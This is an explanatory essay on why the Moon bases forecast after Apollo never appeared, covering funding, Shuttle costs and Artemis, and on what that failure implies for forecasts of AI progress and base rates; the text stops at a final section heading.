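# Moon-base forecasts after Apollo as a warning for AI forecasts

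## What did people expect in space by 2000, and why?

Around the time of the first Moon landing in 1969, NASA planners, professional forecasters and film-makers expected that by 2000 people would live in permanent Moon bases and fly into space routinely. Nobody has built such a base, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Sceptics now use the episode as a warning against forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) that assume a period of fast, expensive progress will continue far into the future. How well the warning applies depends partly on what people forecast in the 1960s and why, because their expectations and reasons varied.

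In 1951 the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, and soon afterwards the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, laid out a sequence of steps into space: satellites, people in orbit, a large space station, reusable shuttles, then voyages to the Moon, Venus and Mars. Most of the public took this for fiction, according to a 2007 retrospective in Project Syndicate. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. NASA, the American space agency, was founded the following year and adopted most of the steps in its 1959 long-range plan. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed there in July 1969.

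The world went from its first satellite to a man on the Moon in twelve years. A forecaster who assumed that the next thirty years would keep that pace was using extrapolation, which means extending a past trend at its past rate. Time's *The Futurists* (1966), an essay on the new profession of forecasting, called extrapolation the profession's basic tool. The trend in such a forecast is usually one of output, meaning what the technology can do, such as how far a rocket can carry a crew. Output depends on input, meaning the money and people (and in computing, the machine power) that go into the technology. Apollo's input was a funding surge, a rapid rise in spending on one technology that cannot continue at the same rate for long. Anyone who extends the output trend and ignores the input assumes that somebody will keep paying. A conditional forecast makes that assumption explicit by stating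 a condition, such as a budget, that must be met for the forecast to hold.

### The official plan

In February 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, set up the Space Task Group to advise him on what should follow Apollo. Vice President Spiro Agnew chaired it, and its members included the Secretary of Defense and the head of NASA, Thomas Paine. NASA had no approved crewed flights beyond about 1975. NASA's *55 Years Ago* (2024) recounts that the agency's officials had been too focused on the landing to think much about what came next, but that their ideas then grew quickly. In January 1969 they agreed on a twelve-person station in Earth orbit by 1975, with an outpost for up to a hundred people to follow. By June they had added a lunar base by 1976 and a shuttle to serve the station by 1977.

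The Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program*, which reached Nixon in September 1969, was more guarded. It said that a station in lunar orbit, followed by a base on the surface, "could be deployed as early as the latter half of the decade", meaning the 1970s. It recommended a crewed Mars mission before the end of the century as a long-range goal but not as an immediate commitment, and it tied the dates to budgets.

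| Programme | NASA's annual spending | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Option I | From $4 billion up to $8–10 billion in 1980 | A lunar surface base, a station in lunar orbit, a 50-person base in Earth orbit, and a crewed Mars mission in the mid-1980s |
| Option II | About $4 billion for two years, a peak of $5.7 billion in 1976, then nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | A shuttle and an Earth-orbit station in 1977, other major steps later than in Option I, a crewed Mars mission in 1986 |
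| Option III | As Option II, without the later peak for Mars | As Option II, with the decision on Mars put off |
| Low option | A gradual fall to $2–3 billion | A larger robotic programme, and no crewed flight once Apollo and its follow-on missions ended |

The group also described an upper bound to these options, a programme limited only by technology. It judged this programme technically achievable but rejected it because the cost would "substantially exceed predicted funding capabilities". Agnew and Paine both recommended Option II.

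The report's forecasts depend on funding. With at least twice the money, the United States would get a lunar base and an expedition to Mars; with half to three-quarters of the money, its astronauts would stay on Earth. The group knew that NASA's spending had fallen from almost $6 billion a year to about $4 billion over the previous three years. Nixon took up none of the options, so the lack of a Moon base does not refute the Option I timetable, whose condition was never met. It does count against the 1976 date NASA gave in June, if that date was a prediction. An agency asking for money has reasons to name an early date whether or not it expects to meet it.

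Even if Congress had voted the full Option I budget, the Moon base would have depended on reusable spacecraft turning out cheap to fly, a condition the group did not price. Every option that included future human spaceflight relied on a new transport system that would carry people and cargo to orbit "on a routine aircraft-like basis". For the Moon, a reusable shuttle would climb to low Earth orbit, a reusable nuclear-powered stage would cross to lunar orbit, and a small "tug" would take people and equipment down to the surface. The station in lunar orbit would use the same module as the one around the Earth. The group expected development of the shuttle and of the Earth-orbit station each to cost around $1 billion a year at its peak, and it assumed that good design would make the system economical to use.

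### The experts' dates

Forecasters outside the government gave dates without budgets. The most elaborate attempt came from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute with close ties to the military. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used RAND's Delphi method. Experts answered a questionnaire separately, received a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own answers. There were four rounds, about two months apart. Keeping the experts apart was meant to stop the most eloquent or eminent person from settling the matter. For each development, the experts estimated the year by which it had a 50 per cent chance of happening, and Gordon and Helmer reported the median.

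Gordon and Helmer used these medians to sketch the future. By 1984, there would be a permanent lunar base (the questionnaire specified ten men staying indefinitely), and crews would have flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars, and mining and rocket propellant production would be under way on the Moon. A lunar colony with regularly scheduled commercial traffic appeared only in the sketch for 2100, which they offered as a picture of what thoughtful people found conceivable.

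The sketches are worded more firmly than the answers they were based on. "Will have been established" means that the median expert judged the odds to be even. Still, the panels were confident about the longer run. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which an expert felt 90 per cent sure, and it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 per cent year. At that ratio, an even chance within 20 years, by 1984, becomes a 90 per cent chance within 36 years, by 2000.

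It is doubtful that the panel used much independent judgement in choosing those dates. Across all subjects, answers varied more for events further in the future. When the median date was *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*, so an event expected in 2000 would have a range of about 1988 to 2024. But for space events less than 15 years off, the ranges were "remarkably narrow", which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm official timetable that the specialists expected to keep to. On the near future, then, the panel was largely repeating NASA's schedule, and its later dates presumably started from there. The panel was also small, since each panel in the study returned only about 15 questionnaires a round. Time reported that 82 scientists had agreed on a lunar base long before 2000, but 82 was the total for all six panels,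 whose subjects ranged from automation to the prevention of war.

The same study shows how the space forecasts could have accounted for spending. RAND's panel on future weapons gave one set of dates assuming that policy stayed the same, and another assuming that the government ordered a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. When its members had to name a single date, and so had to guess whether a crash programme would happen, the precision of their answers fell by 30 per cent. Gordon and Helmer published no such pair of dates for space, although space was the field that actually had a crash programme. A minority of the space panel did argue that manufacturing on the Moon was at least 50 years away, because carrying the machinery there would be prohibitively expensive. That objection appears in the questionnaires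 but not in the sketch of 2000.

Three years later Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred new technologies they thought "very likely" to arrive before the end of the century. The list included permanent lunar installations, again without a budget. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, and readers have disagreed about what that meant. It could mean that they expected at least 90 of the hundred to arrive by 2000, or that they gave at least 90 of them a good chance, somewhere between 65 and 90 per cent each. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, leans towards the bolder reading in its analysis, because Kahn and Wiener added a separate list of 25 "less likely but important possibilities". They were too confident on either reading. *What can past technology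 forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half of the hundred had arrived by 2000.

These forecasts are easier to fault than the Task Group's because they specified no budget. Kahn and Wiener could not later blame a lack of funding, because their "very likely" had to account for the chance that the money would not come.

### The film and the waiting list

Many people who never read a forecast saw *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Stanley Kubrick released in April 1968, fifteen months before the Moon landing. Clarke co-wrote the screenplay. The film shows a winged shuttle, a Moon base, a crewed voyage to the outer solar system, and a wheel-shaped space station 900 feet across that rotates to give its occupants the weight they would have on the Moon. Many of the occupants are on their way to the Moon. This too followed the engineers, who thought of a station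 as the place to assemble expeditions.

In an essay on life in the year 2001, Clarke offered possible futures "without pretending to predict which will come to be". The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* was not a forecast either, but it carried authority because it resembled the official space programme. The two were alike because NASA's 1959 plan had adopted steps that Clarke and von Braun proposed, and Clarke then helped Kubrick put the same steps on screen. RAND's space experts also relied on NASA's timetable, so the agreement between planners, experts and film-makers counts for much less than three independent opinions.

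The shuttle in the film carries the colours of Pan American World Airways, and the real airline kept a list of people who wanted to fly to the Moon. It began in 1964, when an Austrian journalist asked a Viennese travel agent to book him a seat and the agent passed the request on. Smithsonian magazine's *Space Tourism’s First Small Steps* reports that the list had about 100 names until Christmas Eve 1968, when astronauts on Apollo 8 read from Genesis to a television audience and Pan Am's head, Juan Trippe, telephoned a broadcaster about the list. It had 25,000 names by the day of the landing and more than 93,000, from 90 countries, when the airline closed it in March 1971. Ronald Reagan was on it. Pan Am estimated a one-way fare at about $14,000, or six cents a mile. Its rival TWA applied to the American aviation regulator for permission to serve the Moon.

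The "First Moon Flights" Club's membership list is imperfect evidence of what people believed. Membership was free, as Humanities (2022) notes, so a name on the list shows interest and perhaps a sense of humour. Smithsonian magazine doubts that the airline expected to fly anyone soon. A museum curator quoted in another Smithsonian magazine article claims only that the membership cards record a hope that leaving the planet would become as ordinary as taking an airliner. The projected date for the first flights was 2000. Gordon and Helmer's sketch of that year included mining on the Moon but no scheduled flights to it.

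### Stine's speed curve

In May 1961, the month of Kennedy's commitment to a Moon landing, the American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine published an article titled "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". He plotted the top speed of vehicles against time, extended the line, and wrote that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". Sullivan (1996) reproduces the passage in *PREDICTION*.

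Stine's curve rose faster than an exponential, with each doubling quicker than the one before. A quantity that doubles every ten years is finite at every date. But if the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years and the curve goes vertical at a fixed date. Stine extended other trends the same way. By those projections, a single person would command as much energy as the Sun gives out by 1981, and anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. An illustration showed a couple dining above the swimming pool and golf course of a domed lunar colony, though Sullivan notes that Stine gave no date for it. Stine's extrapolations were not all wrong, and Sullivan credits him with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power.

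Stine may have been half joking. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, reads the article as a deliberate provocation aimed at timid fellow writers, and says the curve misled because it joined "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories" as though they were one. Speed records pass from one kind of machine to another, say from the train to the aeroplane to the rocket, and each kind has its own limits. The combined line keeps rising only while somebody keeps inventing faster kinds of machine and somebody else pays to build them. Stine accepted that the speeds he projected would need a major scientific breakthrough, and took the curve as evidence that one was coming. They would also need an enormous supply of energy, and for that he pointed to his energy curve, which was rising just as steeply. He thus relied on one extrapolation to supply what another required, and neither curve took funding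 into account.

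## Why did the moon bases never come?

NASA's spending, on which the forecasts depended, began to fall three years before the first Moon landing. It peaked at $5.9 billion in the 1966 budget year, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2010, Historical Tables*. That was 4.4 per cent of all federal spending, by the percentages in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. In 1975 NASA spent $3.3 billion, or 1.0 per cent. Prices had risen by about two-thirds by then, so the agency could buy roughly a third as much as at the peak.

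| Budget year (July to June) | NASA spending | Share of federal spending | What American crews did in orbit or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $1.3 billion | 1.2% | First American in orbit |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% | First docking with another craft |
| 1968 | $4.7 billion | 2.7% | Nothing, after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967 |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% | First flight around the Moon |
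| 1970 | $3.8 billion | 1.9% | First two Moon landings |
| 1972 | $3.4 billion | 1.5% | Two more landings |
| 1973 | $3.3 billion | 1.3% | Last landing, first American space station |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% | Nothing |

NASA's achievements kept growing while its resources shrank because a space agency pays for a rocket years before it flies. By September 1969, two months after the landing, the Space Task Group counted about 190,000 people working on NASA's programmes, down from a peak of 420,000. James Webb had closed the Saturn V production line in 1968, his last year running the agency. The Saturn V was the only American rocket that could send a crew to the Moon, and NASA never bought more than the original fifteen. A forecaster who followed only the missions in 1969 would have thought the programme was speeding up, although the shrinking workforce and the closed production line showed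 that it was winding down.

### One customer and one order

The federal government was Apollo's only customer, and it had asked only for a man on the Moon by the end of the 1960s. NASA had to win its funding again every year. *Bubbles in Society* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008), a study of the programme's politics and finances, quotes Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy as president in 1963. Johnson wrote that there was "no commitment on succeeding Congresses to supply funds".

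Congress kept funding the Moon landing but economised on what would follow it. At the end of 1966, the White House canvassed congressional leaders and found strong support both for keeping Apollo on schedule and for cutting NASA's spending on later projects. According to Gisler and Sornette, Apollo's share of NASA's budget rose from 10 per cent in 1962 to 70 per cent in 1967. Johnson had been willing to spend a modest amount on a successor to Apollo, but the 1967 Apollo fire damaged confidence in NASA and the Vietnam War widened the deficit.

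The war and Johnson's domestic programmes cost far more than anything NASA had asked for. Military spending rose from $48.8 billion in 1965 to $80.8 billion in 1969, and the increase was more than five times NASA's peak budget. Spending on health and human services more than tripled over the same years, to $15.4 billion. But the war cannot explain the whole decline in NASA's budget, which kept falling between 1969 and 1973 even though military spending fell by nearly $6 billion. Health and human services gained another $10 billion over that period.

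Apollo's success was part of the reason, because it removed the strongest argument for spending on space just before the Space Task Group asked for more money. The group acknowledged in its report that public frustration over Soviet achievements, which had helped win support for the landing in 1961, was gone, and that the United States had won the race for the short term.

Nixon at first sounded positive about the Task Group's options, but then decided that they were too grandiose and expensive, and that NASA should compete for money like any other domestic programme. NASA also cancelled landings it had already planned. It dropped Apollo 20 in January 1970 because it needed the rocket to launch Skylab, a small space station, and two more missions that September because of budget cuts. In 1971 Nixon considered cancelling another two but relented, and they flew in 1972 as the last Apollo landings.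 NASA launched only thirteen of its fifteen Saturn Vs, so it gave up landings for which it already had rockets.

These cuts probably did Nixon little harm with voters. In April 1970 the Harris polling firm asked Americans whether the landing had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years. The New Atlantis reports that 39 per cent thought so and 56 per cent did not, but cautions that pollsters then asked about space irregularly and kept changing the wording. The historian Roger Launius has compared the polls with the common belief that Americans loved the programme, notably in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003). According to *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*, an article that draws on his work, the period around the first landing was the only time more than half the public thought Apollo was worth its cost.

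### Was Apollo a bubble?

Gisler and Sornette doubt that rivalry with the Soviet Union explains Apollo, since the Cold War continued after the programme ended. They call Apollo a social bubble: a period of collective over-enthusiasm in which people commit more money and effort, and take greater personal risks, than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. A few powerful people start the bubble, in this case Kennedy, Johnson and Webb, and others join because they see those people committed. On this view, the belief that there would be stations on the Moon and Mars by 2000 was a typical product of the bubble. They also think such bubbles are useful, because without them societies would be too cautious to attempt anything like Apollo.

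The steep rise and fall of the budget fits this account, but other evidence for it is weaker. To show how readily people took risks, Gisler and Sornette cite John Stapp, who endured about forty times the force of gravity on rocket sleds to test how much deceleration a human body could survive. But Stapp began that research in 1947, long before the Apollo programme. They also quote Shuttle-era astronauts and remark that these sound much like the earlier ones. If people were as brave before and after the funding surge as during it, their bravery is not a sign of a bubble.

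The polling evidence has a similar problem, because Gisler and Sornette count everyone who did not ask for cuts to the space budget as a supporter, including people who had no opinion. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the budget and 16 per cent wanted to increase it, which Gisler and Sornette record as "66% positive". Three and a half years later, 40 per cent wanted cuts and 14 per cent wanted an increase, which they record as "60% positive". They also put NASA's peak budget at $4.5 billion, well below the official $5.9 billion, though their figures and the official ones both peak in 1966 and then fall.

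The larger difficulty is telling a bubble from a purchase. Gisler and Sornette justify the word "over-enthusiasm" by how quickly the enthusiasm faded after the landing. But a government that wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and stopped paying once it had, would produce the same pattern without having misjudged anything. Distinguishing the two would require an estimate of what the victory was worth to the United States in 1961, which they do not offer.

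Sornette had already picked Apollo as one of five cases to illustrate the theory, along with Britain's railway shares in the 1840s, the cloning of mammals, the internet boom and the effort to read the human genome. Gisler, Sornette and Woodard (2010) later found a social bubble in the genome effort as well, in *Exuberant innovation*. Cases chosen because they fit a theory cannot show how often it fails. But the theory does suggest how a funding surge can grow beyond what its backers will support for long, which is enough to make the 1969 forecasts look fragile, whether or not the spending was irrational.

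### The part that got its money

The Space Shuttle's delay suggests that money was not the only obstacle to the post-Apollo plan. The Shuttle was the one large piece of the plan that did get funded. Nixon approved it in January 1972, and NASA expected the first flight in 1979, but it didn't fly until 1981.

The price mattered more than the delay. In the early 1970s, NASA planned on about 50 Shuttle flights a year at roughly $10 million each. The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years, an average of four to five flights a year and never more than nine. Two flights killed all seven people aboard, and each accident stopped flights for more than two years. The whole programme cost about $1.5 billion per flight in 2010 dollars, about thirty times the promised figure after inflation. That comparison is a little unfair, because the promised figure left out development costs. NASA's own narrower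 estimate, about $450 million a flight, is still eight to ten times what it had promised.

The Shuttle flew too rarely to bring down its cost per flight, and the high cost put off the customers it needed to fly more often. A reusable spacecraft needs a large permanent staff to inspect and repair it, and NASA had to pay that staff however often the Shuttle flew. Suppose the staff and facilities cost $3 billion a year. That is $60 million per flight if the Shuttle flies 50 times a year, but $600 million if it flies five times.

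More funding at the start might have produced a Shuttle that cost less to run. NASA had wanted a fully reusable vehicle, but Nixon's budget officials would not pay to develop one, so NASA settled for a design that threw away its main fuel tank on every launch. However, much of the work between flights went into the parts that did come back, especially the engines and the heat-resistant tiles, and a fully reusable vehicle would have had more such parts to maintain.

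The space station shows how these costs affected the rest of the plan. The Task Group had wanted one in Earth orbit in 1977, as an early step. President Ronald Reagan approved a station in 1984, and its first element reached orbit in 1998. NASA puts the total at 37 Shuttle flights, two decades of work and more than $100 billion. At 50 flights a year, the Shuttle could have made those 37 trips in nine months.

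### Three more attempts

President George H. W. Bush ordered a return to the Moon in 1989, and his son George W. Bush did the same in 2004. In 2008, Gisler and Sornette wrote that astronauts would be back on the Moon by 2020 if all went to plan. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026), both presidents' plans failed for lack of money, the second after Barack Obama took office during a deep recession.

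Donald Trump revived the effort in his first term, and the resulting programme is called Artemis. Money was short again, but SpacePolicyOnline also blames technical delays with the spacesuits, the Orion capsule's heat shield, and the lunar lander that SpaceX is developing from its Starship rocket.

In April 2026 Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon without landing, the first crew to make the trip since 1972. NASA had planned to land a crew on the next mission, Artemis III, but changed the plan in February 2026. The crew will now stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. As of late October, NASA was still aiming to fly that mission in the summer of 2027 and to land a crew with Artemis IV in 2028, according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026).

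NASA also has a Moon base programme again, which it announced in March 2026. NASA's *Moon Base* (2026) schedules robotic exploration around the lunar south pole until 2029 and the first power and communications equipment by 2032. NASA will start to assemble a permanent outpost after that, 56 years later than its planners had in mind in June 1969. So far the programme consists mainly of contracts and hardware under construction. In November 2026 NASA chose eight companies for the next round of robotic deliveries, and it has scheduled the first launch for the base before the end of the year. It hopes for up to 30 robotic landings from 2027 on. Companies had launched four landers under the delivery scheme by March 2026, and SpacePolicyOnline counts one of them as a complete success.

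Unlike the 1969 plan, NASA's current plan does not ask for a bigger budget. NASA has received about $25 billion a year since 2023, not adjusted for inflation, and SpacePolicyOnline reports that it plans to spend $20 billion on the base over seven years. Some of that money comes from pausing a planned station in lunar orbit. Jared Isaacman, who runs NASA, insists that its budget is enough and that the agency only has to spend it differently. The forecast therefore depends on cost. Like the Shuttle's planners, NASA is counting on reusable spacecraft to make flights cheaper and more frequent. After the first landings, it intends to buy commercial ones for "frequent and affordable crewed missions", at first every six months.

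The political motive also resembles Apollo's. NASA wants to land before China, which plans to put people on the Moon by 2030. If the Americans win, supporters of the base could lose their best argument in Congress, as supporters of Apollo's successors did.

### Funding, cost and demand

NASA's budget is enough to explain why there was no lunar base in 1976. The agency spent about $2.2 billion in 1975, measured in 1969 prices. That was within the range of the Task Group's lowest option, which would have ended human spaceflight. NASA never built the nuclear-powered stage, the tug or the base, so nobody found out whether they would have worked or what they would have cost.

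Funding explains less about why there was no base by 2000. From 1975 to the mid-1990s NASA's share of federal spending stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 per cent. That was far below the Apollo peak, but it was steady, and at the Shuttle's prices it paid for flights to Earth orbit and the beginnings of a station there. If the Shuttle had cost $10 million a flight, the same funding might have paid for a small base on the Moon. A minority on RAND's panel had objected to the cost of carrying machinery to the Moon, which turned out to be the weak point in the forecasts.

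Demand is harder to separate from the other two, because a government's budget is also the demand of a single customer. Congress cut that budget largely because it already had the Moon landing it had paid for, and it did so even where continuing would have cost comparatively little, as with the cancelled landings. Private customers have not taken the government's place. In March 2026 NASA conceded that it did not expect a commercial market for stations in Earth orbit any time soon, and SpacePolicyOnline reports that Isaacman said the agency "cannot force an orbital economy to exist". Nobody knows how many people would have paid Pan Am's $14,000 fare to the Moon, since no one has ever been able to offer it.

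## How much can one failed forecast count for?

By the 1990s people were citing the missing Moon bases in arguments about computers. In October 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of AI, told a futurist mailing list called Extropians that the Singularity would most probably come in 2008. The Singularity is the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to predict. He extrapolated this date from other people's forecasts. By his count, the expected year had moved from 2035 to 2020 between 1980 and 1995. If it kept moving one year earlier each year, then in about 2008 forecasters would expect the Singularity that same year.

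Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, replied that Moon bases and a crewed trip to Jupiter had seemed plausible when *2001* came out, and that people had been predicting AI in 20 to 30 years since the 1950s. He thought computing was on an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, as sewing machine speeds had. Yudkowsky objected that the space forecasts were wild optimism, not extrapolation. The next day Finney answered that a curve of the fastest or highest anyone had travelled, extended from about 1970, would have put people at Jupiter by 2000. He also cited Stine's speed curve.

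Finney then predicted that computing would hit "a big wall" within ten years, and doubted that performance per dollar would double five times by 2007. He was probably wrong. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every year or two, the pattern known as Moore's law, although clock speeds stalled around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot. Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity, 2008, also passed without one. The failed Moon-base forecasts gave Finney a reason to doubt both trends, but he couldn't tell from them which one would stop.

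Michael Lorrey (1997), in a reply under the same title, argued that space technology had stagnated because it depended on public policy and military strategy and had no market driving it. If so, the case is weak evidence about computers, which had millions of paying customers.

### The Boeing engineer

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking website, made the argument at greater length in a talk to designers, published as Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014). He asked them to imagine a Boeing engineer in 1965. Airliner speeds had risen in that engineer's lifetime from 170 kilometres an hour in the 1920s to 333 in the 1930s, 480 in the 1940s and nearly 1,000 in the 1950s. Boeing's best people were working on an airliner that would fly at 2,900. The engineer would have expected supersonic travel everywhere and bases on the Moon by 2014. But Boeing's newest airliner in 2014 was slightly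 slower than its first big jet.

Cegłowski's explanation starts with diminishing returns. Each increase in speed needed more exotic materials and much more fuel, so faster aircraft cost more to design and run. Supersonic flight also had side effects that the designers had not expected anyone to mind. The US Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months and found that people disliked the noise, and the exhaust damaged the ozone layer. Finally, existing aircraft were good enough, because very few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

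He then told the same story about computers. Intel gave up on a 7-gigahertz chip because it produced 150 watts of heat, and put several slower processors on each chip instead. Putting everything online was beginning to cause social harm. Customers were moving from desktops to laptops and phones, and they didn't mind the weaker processors because a phone was fast enough for pictures, calls and the web. He said Intel could probably build a 20-gigahertz processor, just as Boeing could build an airliner that flew at three times the speed of sound, but it would not. He concluded that the "exponential sleigh ride" was over and that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

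Some of this has held up. Nobody sells a 20-gigahertz processor, and the forecast for 2060 still has 34 years to run. But Cegłowski also thought the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people did not need it, and AI developers have since bought as much of it as they could get. One measure of the result is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of data from the evaluation group METR, cites a horizon of four minutes at a 50 per cent success rate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more. The reanalysis disputes METR's statistical method, but a change of method could hardly explain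 so large a difference.

The weak step in the talk was calling a technology "good enough", because people can judge that only against the uses they already have. In 2014 few people had a use for the computing power that today's AI needs. The claim was safer for aircraft, because airlines had sold supersonic travel on Concorde for about 25 years and knew roughly how many people would pay for it.

By 2025 writers were applying the comparison directly to AI. A post on the software blog Codemanship, *Will The Money People Pull The Plug On The A.I. "Space Race"?* (2025), called artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) "the Moon city of A.I." and compared the leading models to the Moon landings in scale and cost. Its author recalled hearing as a child that space hotels were only years away. The author expected investors to withdraw funding, as Apollo's backers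 had, because AI depended on subsidy and had found no use that came close to justifying its cost, but said only that this would happen "perhaps quite soon". The post also said that language models were becoming less reliable and that general intelligence was receding by generations, but the following eighteen months did not support either claim.

### One case and a base rate

Muehlhauser (2019) observed in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works consist of anecdotes. Its defenders list some successes, and its sceptics list some failures. The Moon-base forecasts belong among the failures. One case cannot show how likely an AI forecast is to fail in the same way. That requires a base rate, meaning how often comparable forecasts have failed.

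One case is weak evidence about how often forecasts made during a funding surge fail. Suppose someone starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so their best estimate is 50 per cent. After seeing one failure, they should raise it to 67 per cent, but the range that holds 90 per cent of the probability still runs from about 22 to 97 per cent. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes that they drew the case at random. Writers pick Apollo because its forecasts failed memorably, and they could have found one such case whether failures were common or rare.

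A proper base rate requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases judged comparable. The rule for inclusion must be written before anyone looks at the outcomes. One possible rule is that spending on a technology at least quadrupled within five years, which would admit Apollo. The class must also include technologies that kept improving after such a surge, which are easy to miss because they don't become cautionary tales. The base rate also requires a single definition of failure, such as output twenty years later being less than half of what the trend implied.

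Nobody seems to have assembled such a class. Gisler and Sornette's set of "social bubbles" is a start, but they chose the cases to illustrate a theory. Their cases also show why the definition of failure matters. British railway shares crashed in the 1840s and internet shares crashed in 2000, but the railways stayed and internet use kept growing. An investor would count both as failures, while someone forecasting what the technology could do might count neither.

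In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied most of the method needed here to a different question. For 53 technologies, they forecast costs from various past dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the expected error grows with the length of the forecast. Trends sometimes broke, but not so sharply or so often that forecasting was useless.

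Two of Farmer and Lafond's examples show why one case is weak evidence. Solar panels and nuclear power both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Between 1956 and 2013, the inflation-adjusted price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. A forecaster who looked only at nuclear power would have had a persuasive but wrong reason to doubt that solar panels would get cheaper. However, Farmer and Lafond's data cover costs, and they did not select technologies on the basis of a funding surge, so their results cannot show how often trends continue after one.

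### The scored forecasts

The nearest systematic evidence on the Moon-base forecasts comes from people who have graded old predictions. Albright had eight technical experts rate each of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 per cent passed, whereas Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent.

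About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication passed, while no other field, including aerospace, did better than 50 per cent. The experts gave top marks to the widespread use of computers in business and some of the lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The difference between fields might partly reflect how hard the forecasts were. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is unclear which forecasts were bold and which were obvious.

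Open Philanthropy later commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead, and could determine the outcomes of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time. The study has no separate category for space, but its documents include two by NASA from the 1970s, *Outlook for Space* and *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000*.

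| Forecasts | Number checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | 28 | 68% |
| NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology* | 37 | 41% |
| Kahn and Wiener | 32 | 38% |
| Gordon and Helmer | 61 | 16% |
| All technology forecasts | 128 | 37% |
| All forecasts | 435 | 35% |

NASA's good scores do not vindicate the Moon-base forecasts, because the agency wrote both documents after the funding surge had ended, when it knew roughly how little money it would have. The scores also depended partly on judgement, since Mullins's team had to interpret the wording of all 28 forecasts from *Outlook for Space* to some degree.

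Forecasts extrapolated from quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and those from expert opinion 16 per cent, even though extrapolation gets much of the blame for the Moon-base forecasts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's study, so this is close to a comparison of one document with a few others. Muehlhauser, who commissioned this evaluation of past forecasts, found its results hard to learn from and its random-guess benchmark unconvincing.

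Mullins also found that, for events that eventually happened, forecasters were as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early. This seems to contradict the usual complaint that futurists are over-optimistic, but the finding excludes forecasts such as a Moon base that never arrived, because they have no arrival date to compare with the prediction. The experts' main error was to forecast things that did not happen at all. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in this part of the analysis had come true, on average about six years earlier than the experts expected.

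The split by field is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters, because AI runs on computers and forecasts about computers have done better than forecasts about spacecraft. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), an earlier study by the same company, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Fye and colleagues could not explain why, and they did not list field among the factors with a statistically significant effect. Albright wondered whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable. If so, AI forecasts share this advantage only to the extent that AI progress comes from cheaper computing rather than rising budgets.

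Past forecasts about AI have a poorer record than forecasts about computers in general. Gordon and Helmer's sketch of the year 2000 included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The phrase is too vague to score, but few people in 2000 would have said they owned one. So how much one failed forecast can count for depends on whether AI is classed as computing, as a funding surge or as a field with its own history of missed dates, and the scored forecasts can't show which is right.

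### Saying when

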